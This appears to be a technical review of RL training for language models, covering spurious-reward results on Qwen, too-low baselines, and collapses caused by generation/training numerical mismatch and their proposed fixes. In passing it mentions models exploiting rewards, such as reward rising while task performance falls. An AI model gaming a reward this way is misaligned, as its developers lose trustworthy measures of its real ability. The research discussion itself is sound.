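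To show that the gains don't come only from Qwen's memorization of test problems, the researchers trained a version of Llama already fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but training broke down at around step 150. The score also rose with clipping. However, the researchers describe both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1 as contaminated on MATH-500, so memorization could also explain these gains.

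The length limit is another possible explanation for this gain. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested a similar model, a Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, which scored 60.1% with a limit of 3,000 tokens and 88.1% with a limit of 8,000. Random rewards might have raised the Llama model's score just by shortening its answers, so that more of them finished within the limit.

Chen and colleagues' explanation is that random rewards harm stronger models less. They compare the total advantage that correct answers receive under a correct reward and under a random one, before dividing by the standard deviation. If 8 of 16 answers are correct, the correct reward gives them a total of 4. If 14 are correct, it gives them 1.75. The random reward gives them zero on average, so the stronger model loses less, but both models lose the whole advantage. This may explain why stronger models have steadier training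 curves, but not why the curves would rise.

### Baselines that were too low

The size of the improvement also depends on the score before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*. They found that most had reported much lower starting scores than those published by the model's developers or measured in standardised tests. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the original did when tested properly. Better prompts, sampling settings and length limits would have raised the original model's score as much without training.

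Shao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its official prompt template. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' tests, the same model did much better without any template, or with four worked examples. Using those scores as the baseline changes the gains considerably:

| Prompt for the original model | Original score | Gain from random rewards | Gain from correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official template | 49.4% | 21.4 points | 29.1 points |
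| Four worked examples | 61.6% | 9.2 points | 16.9 points |
| No template | 69.0% | 1.8 points | 9.5 points |

The scores come from two groups whose test settings may have differed, so the last two rows are approximate. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a review of the paper, made a similar rough correction and estimated the gain from random rewards at about 5 points. Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent improvement only brought the model up to its score without a template.

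On this evidence, random rewards mostly helped the model cope with a prompt that didn't suit it. Correct rewards still beat random ones by 7.7 points, whichever baseline is used. A low baseline makes the effect of random rewards less impressive, but it can't explain how they helped the model cope with the prompt.

Shao and colleagues still give clipping as their main explanation. In their revised abstract, from February 2026, they write that large gains on Qwen models can arise without genuine improvement in capability. In the ICML 2026 version, *Spurious Rewards*, they recommend testing new methods on several model families and including random or wrong rewards as a control, much as Li and colleagues had recommended for offline learning.

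### What would settle the dispute

Resolving the disagreement over clipping would require a larger version of an experiment both groups have already run. They would train the same model with and without clipping, using the same prompt and training program, and average the results over dozens of seeds. If clipping is responsible for the published gains, the average should rise only with clipping. If it rises in both cases, something else must contribute. If it stays flat in both, the published gains came from lucky runs.

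Each trained model should also be compared with the original model in the original's best setting, with no template and a length limit that lets it finish its answers. If the gain from random rewards disappears, the training only made up for a poor prompt.

Testing the role of memory requires new problems that match MATH-500 in style and difficulty, since sums are too different. A more direct test would take two copies of a model whose training data is public, such as OLMo, continue pretraining one on the MATH-500 problems and solutions, and then train both with random rewards. If only that copy improved on MATH-500, memory would be the cause. A second pair, with and without extra examples of solving problems in Python, would test the explanation based on habits in the same way.

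## Training collapses blamed on the algorithm or the reward, 2025–2026

Reinforcement learning of a language model can go well for hundreds of steps and then collapse, with rewards and test scores falling sharply. From 2025, several groups traced such collapses to a mismatch between two programs that should compute identical probabilities but don't. This fault is less visible than the more obvious possible causes, such as the learning algorithm, its settings, or a reward that the model has learned to exploit. The groups still disagree about what causes the damage and where to repair it.

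### Two programs with the same weights

Generating answers takes most of the time in this kind of training, so engineers do it with software built for speed, such as vLLM, and compute the updates with separate training software, such as FSDP. Both programs load the same weights and do mathematically the same calculation, but their results differ slightly because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of operations.

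In BF16, the 16-bit number format that most language-model training uses, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. If a program adds 0.003 to 1 twice and rounds after each addition, the result is still 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.006, and 1.006 rounds up to 1.0078. The generating software writes one token at a time while the training software processes a whole answer at once, so they often add numbers in different orders.

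The mismatch between the generating software and the training software barely changes the probabilities of most tokens, but it changes a few by a lot. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. The generating software continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training software, given the same weights and text, ranked a colon and a line break first. In a run with a smaller model, the average gap was small, but the log-probabilities of some tokens differed by nearly 1, so one probability was about 2.7 times the other.

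A basic policy-gradient update assumes that the answers come from the policy it is updating. The correct update averages R × ∇ log π(y | x) over answers y drawn from the training software's policy, π, where R is the reward and x is the prompt. But the answers actually come from the generating software's policy, μ. GRPO's clipping doesn't detect the difference between π and μ, because its usual probability ratio compares old and new probabilities that both come from the training software.

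Small gaps also compound, since an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose the training software gives every token a probability 0.1% lower than the generating software does, a ratio of 0.999. Over 8,000 tokens, the ratio for the whole answer is 0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0003. Real gaps go in both directions and partly cancel, so the last column assumes independent random gaps of about 1% per token:

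| Answer length | Ratio if every token's ratio is 0.999 | Typical error with random gaps of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.90 | a factor of 1.1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.37 | a factor of 1.4 |
| 8,000 tokens | 0.0003 | a factor of 2.4 |

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Beyond Precision* that the resulting error in the gradient is at most a constant times T² for an answer of T tokens. One factor of T comes from adding up the errors at each token. The other comes from the growing chance, as the answer goes on, that the two policies would have written different text before each token. This is an upper limit, so doubling the length needn't quadruple the actual error.

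Compressing the model to generate answers faster widens the gap. Verma found that 18.6% of token ratios fell outside 0.8 to 1.2, the usual clipping limits, when the generating software stored the weights in 4 bits. With an 8-bit format for the model's stored intermediate results, the compressed and uncompressed versions assigned the highest probability to different tokens roughly 40% of the time.

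### Corrections inside the algorithm

In 2025, the developers of MiniMax-M1 tried an early fix by computing the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers. Later tests showed that this wasn't enough to prevent collapses. Other researchers instead changed the algorithm to use importance sampling, which weights each sample by its probability under the policy being trained divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. If the training software gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the generating software gives it 0.2, its weight is 1.5.

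Yao and colleagues (2025) weighted each token separately and capped the weights. Later that year, Jiacai Liu and colleagues objected that this leaves the gradient biased, because it corrects for the choice of each token but not for the chance of reaching the text before it. They instead used one weight for the whole answer and discarded answers whose weight exceeded a limit. Without the limit, whole-answer weights are correct on average, but they vary so much for long answers that learning is slow.

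Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, compared these corrections on a test designed to rule out impossible problems as an excuse. They sampled 40 answers to each problem in a mathematics dataset and kept the 1,460 problems that a small reasoning model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. The model could already solve every problem occasionally, so a sound algorithm should bring its training accuracy close to 100%. They ran the test in two training frameworks, VeRL and Oat:

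| Algorithm | Number format | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, without its length bias | BF16 | 73% in VeRL, 84% in Oat | collapsed |
| The same, with a capped weight per token | BF16 | 82% in VeRL, 88% in Oat | collapsed |
| The same, with one weight per answer | BF16 | 95% | stable but slow |
| Plain policy gradient, with one weight per answer | FP16 | 99% | stable |

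The last row did best, with a simpler algorithm and a different number format. The first three rows alone would suggest that GRPO was unstable and needed a more careful algorithm.

Even with the stable correction, the model trained in BF16 scored 34% on the AIME 2024 exam, compared with 39% for FP16. Qi and colleagues attribute this to a gap that no such correction can close. The corrections make the update right for the training software's policy, but the generating software produces the answers that are tested and that users see. *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* (2026) likewise argues that training should optimise the policy in use.

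### A more precise number format

BF16 and FP16 both take up 16 bits. BF16 uses 8 of them for a number's size and 7 for its digits, while FP16 uses 5 and 10. FP16 is therefore eight times as precise, and the next number above 1 that it can represent is about 1.00098. But its range is narrow, so small gradients round to zero. Training software avoids this by multiplying the loss by a large factor before computing the gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same factor. BF16 became the standard largely because it doesn't need this step.

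Qi and colleagues first measured the mismatch without training and found that FP16 made it about 24 times smaller for whole answers. The original model wasn't noticeably better at mathematics in FP16, scoring 30.9% on AIME 2024 with a 32,000-token limit, compared with 29.9% in BF16. More precise arithmetic during the test therefore can't explain most of the five-point difference after training.

With FP16 for both generation and training, all the algorithms tested performed almost identically. Much of the difference between them in BF16 had come from how well each one tolerated the numerical mismatch between generation and training. A researcher who compared them only in BF16 could easily have concluded that the best performer was better at learning from rewards.

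An ablation helps separate the mismatch from other effects of coarse rounding. Qi and colleagues kept BF16 for training and increased only the precision of generation. Training stayed stable for longer, and with 32-bit generation it didn't collapse, although generating answers took nearly three times as long. BF16 in the training software therefore wasn't enough to cause the collapse. FP16 also helped with a 14-billion-parameter model, a Llama-derived model and a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. These results are strong evidence that the number format can decide whether a run collapses, but they don't show that FP16 will always prevent it.

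### A smaller learning rate

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems, and the run collapsed at around step 300, just as the mismatch began to grow. A run in FP16 collapsed in a similar way.

Their results for the algorithmic corrections also conflict with those of Qi and colleagues. In their runs, capping the weight on each token was the only correction that prevented the collapse, and most of the others led to a worse collapse than no correction. Qi and colleagues had found that capped token weights failed and whole-answer weights worked. The two groups used different models, weight limits (2 and 3) and numbers of updates per batch (one and four), any of which might explain the conflict. Neither experiment supports a general ranking of the corrections.

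Zhang and colleagues then reduced the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0000001, and the mismatch stayed small for much longer. The software and number format were the same, so the size of the mismatch must depend partly on the weights that training produces. Zhang and colleagues suspect that late in training, the weights reach values where tiny rounding differences have large effects, but they didn't test this directly.

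Using the low rate from the start wastes time, so they designed a schedule. It keeps the initial learning rate for a set number of steps and then halves it at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of the original. The interval depends on answer length, which roughly tripled within a few steps early in each run:

| Model | Step at which answers lengthened | Intervals tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
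| Qwen3-4B-Base | about 110 | 125, 204, 250 | 125 and 204 were stable, 250 only delayed the collapse |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | about 90 | 100, 160, 204 | 160 was best, AIME 2024 accuracy declined with 204 |

They recommend an interval of about 1.8 times the step at which answers lengthen, based on these runs. The schedule stabilised both models and rescued the FP16 run. But they chose 1.8 after seeing how these two models behaved, so they haven't shown that it gives a safe interval for a third model.

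The paper's title calls the mismatch an optimisation problem, which goes further than the evidence. In the paper's own analysis, the progress from one small update is roughly proportional to the learning rate, while the harm from noise is proportional to its square. Dividing the learning rate by 10 therefore divides the progress by 10 and the harm by 100. This holds for noise from any source, including a poor reward or a small batch. The schedule's success shows that smaller steps can prevent the collapse, but not what made the larger steps dangerous.

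### A reference system without the mismatch

A direct test must remove the mismatch without changing the algorithm, reward or learning rate. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, first released in May 2026, does this with VeXact, a program that generates the model's answers. VeXact uses the same model code as the training software and performs its sums in a fixed order, regardless of how many answers it processes at once. Its token probabilities match the training software's bit for bit.

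The researchers first compared VeXact with vLLM by training a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model using REINFORCE, with one update per batch and no clipping that could hide the effect. With vLLM, the model improved until about step 280, then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 score from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, it kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534. Only the generating software differed between the runs, so the mismatch was enough to cause the collapse.

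They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO. VeXact kept the training reward at around 0.93. With vLLM, the outcome depended on which program supplied the old probability in GRPO's ratio:

- When the training software recalculated it, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665.
- When vLLM supplied it, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there.

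The second version uses the correct probability for the policy that generated the answers, but it still fails. The researchers explain that the gradient is calculated for the training software's probabilities, so following it needn't change vLLM's probabilities in the same way. In the first ten steps of another run, 17.3% of the tokens they checked moved in the wrong direction, becoming less likely despite a positive advantage or more likely despite a negative one. With VeXact, every token moved in the right direction.

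When the training software recalculated the old probabilities, the usual estimates of how far each update moved the policy looked normal for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling. An engineer watching those estimates would have had little reason to suspect the software.

VeXact stayed stable with two other random seeds, a Llama model and a second set of mathematics problems. This makes it the strongest evidence that the mismatch alone can cause a collapse, but it doesn't show how many collapses in ordinary practice have this cause. The experiments also covered little besides mathematics.

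VeXact also bears on Qi and colleagues' claim that the BF16 number format is the root cause. The mismatch needs both coarse rounding and different calculations, so removing either one fixes it. The order of the sums wouldn't matter with perfect precision, and coarse rounding wouldn't create a mismatch if the code and the order of the sums were the same.

When the researchers changed the algorithm to cap each token's weight at 2 and discard answers whose total mismatch was too large, the reward also closely followed VeXact's. These changes compensated for a fault in the software. A successful change to the algorithm or the learning rate therefore doesn't prove that either was at fault.

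The main unexplained result is the FP16 run that collapsed. Repeating it with VeXact would show whether the small remaining mismatch was responsible. If the run still collapsed, the learning rate would be the more likely cause.

### Answers that reach the length limit

Some of the noise in training comes from the limit on answer length. If the limit is 8,000 tokens, an attempt that would reach a correct solution at 8,100 receives a reward of 0, the same as an attempt that was nowhere near a solution. Another attempt with the same reasoning might take 7,900 tokens and receive 1.

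Gupta and Joshi credit DAPO's developers with finding that this penalty for cut-off answers adds noise to the reward. DAPO is a 2025 variant of GRPO. Later work on the model AceReason-Nemotron 1.1 showed that leaving cut-off answers out of the update helps only when the length limit is short. This is probably because a short limit cuts off many sound solutions, while an answer that reaches a long limit has more often gone wrong and deserves the penalty.

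Calling the penalty "noise" is slightly misleading, because it falls on long answers and the model can avoid it by writing shorter ones. A short length limit could therefore teach a model to stop reasoning early, and someone looking only at the answers might blame the algorithm's length bias.

This resembles the time-out problem in control tasks, but bootstrapping can't fix it here because GRPO has no value function to estimate whether an unfinished answer would have been correct.

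### Is it ever the algorithm?

The mismatch seems to support Verma's claim that the algorithm is almost never at fault. Verma gives a quick sign of each of the six usual causes, and advises checking them all before changing the algorithm:

| Cause | Sign |
|---|---|
| Data | the original model solves almost none or almost all of the problems |
| Reward | the training reward rises while performance on the task falls |
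| Evaluation | the result changes with the test method, or is no larger than the variation between seeds |
| Connections between frameworks | the reward stays flat and no error message appears |
| Infrastructure | a healthy run suddenly dies, for example because the disk is full |
| Configuration | the run crashes at once, and a setting differs from the documented one |

The mismatch belongs in the fourth row, but the sign given there would not have revealed it, because the reward in these experiments rose for hundreds of steps before it fell.

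Verma's own record is less favourable to the claim. Its longest worked example is a chain of six runs, including the two described in the opening section, that trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the task of repairing bugs in real software. The model issued commands in a sealed environment and, at first, received a reward of 1 only if the program's tests passed. Clip-Cov, in the table, is a clipping rule meant to keep the model's output varied:

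| Run | Main changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SW1 | ordinary GRPO | output shrank to about four tokens within 30 steps |
| SW2 | Clip-Cov and a penalty for drifting from the original model | survived, with fluctuating variety |
| SW3 | stronger Clip-Cov and drift penalty, new learning rate | stable variety, but the reward declined and a length bias appeared |
| SW4 | a different way of averaging the loss over tokens, and partial rewards | first stable reward, then overfitting |
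| SW5 | more tasks, constant learning rate | collapsed around step 20 |
| SW6 | stronger Clip-Cov and drift penalty, lower and gradually falling learning rate, at most 10 turns | stable until step 146, but no better at repairing bugs |

The book presents this as a lesson in changing one thing at a time, but most of the runs changed several at once. A later chapter calls SW2 a bundle of fixes. The book also lists about 280 tasks for SW1 and then describes SW5 as scaling up to 280–300 tasks, so it is unclear how much the data changed.

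The final results, from SW6, fit Verma's view. The run was stable by then, but only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the average reward was 0.181, slightly lower than the 0.196 at step 16. The model received partial rewards for activity such as running commands and editing files, whether or not it repaired anything. Verma blames those rewards, the small number of successes and tasks, and the size of the model. A better policy-gradient formula probably wouldn't have solved these problems.

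The earlier repairs are harder to reconcile with the claim, because SW2, SW3, SW4 and SW6 all changed the clipping, the loss or both. Clipping is the main difference between PPO and a plain policy gradient, and GRPO's length bias comes from the way it averages its loss. Most researchers would call clipping and loss averaging parts of the algorithm, but the book lists several such faults under configuration.

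In another of the book's examples, Verma trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics with GRPO, and the run collapsed by step 10. An update to such a model can change which sub-networks process a token, in which case the old and new probabilities in GRPO's token-level ratio come from different calculations. Verma estimates that this happened to about 10% of tokens per step. GSPO, which uses one averaged ratio for the whole answer, raised accuracy from 1.2% to 29.7% in 20 steps. According to the book, no change to the reward or the data could have fixed the problem, because the ratio itself was wrong. Yet its list of six causes counts token-level ratios on mixture-of-experts models as a configuration error.

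Replacing GRPO with GSPO is a change of algorithm by any ordinary definition. Verma also reports that a later, short GRPO run on the same model remained stable, so GRPO doesn't always fail on that model. The example still contradicts the broad claim.

How far the claim holds depends on what counts as the algorithm. If the term means only the general idea of making better-than-average answers more likely, the algorithm caused almost none of these failures. In the long dispute over PPO and TRPO, the term also included the clipping rule, the probability ratio and the averaging of the loss. By that definition, four of Verma's five attempts to fix the software-repair runs changed the algorithm.
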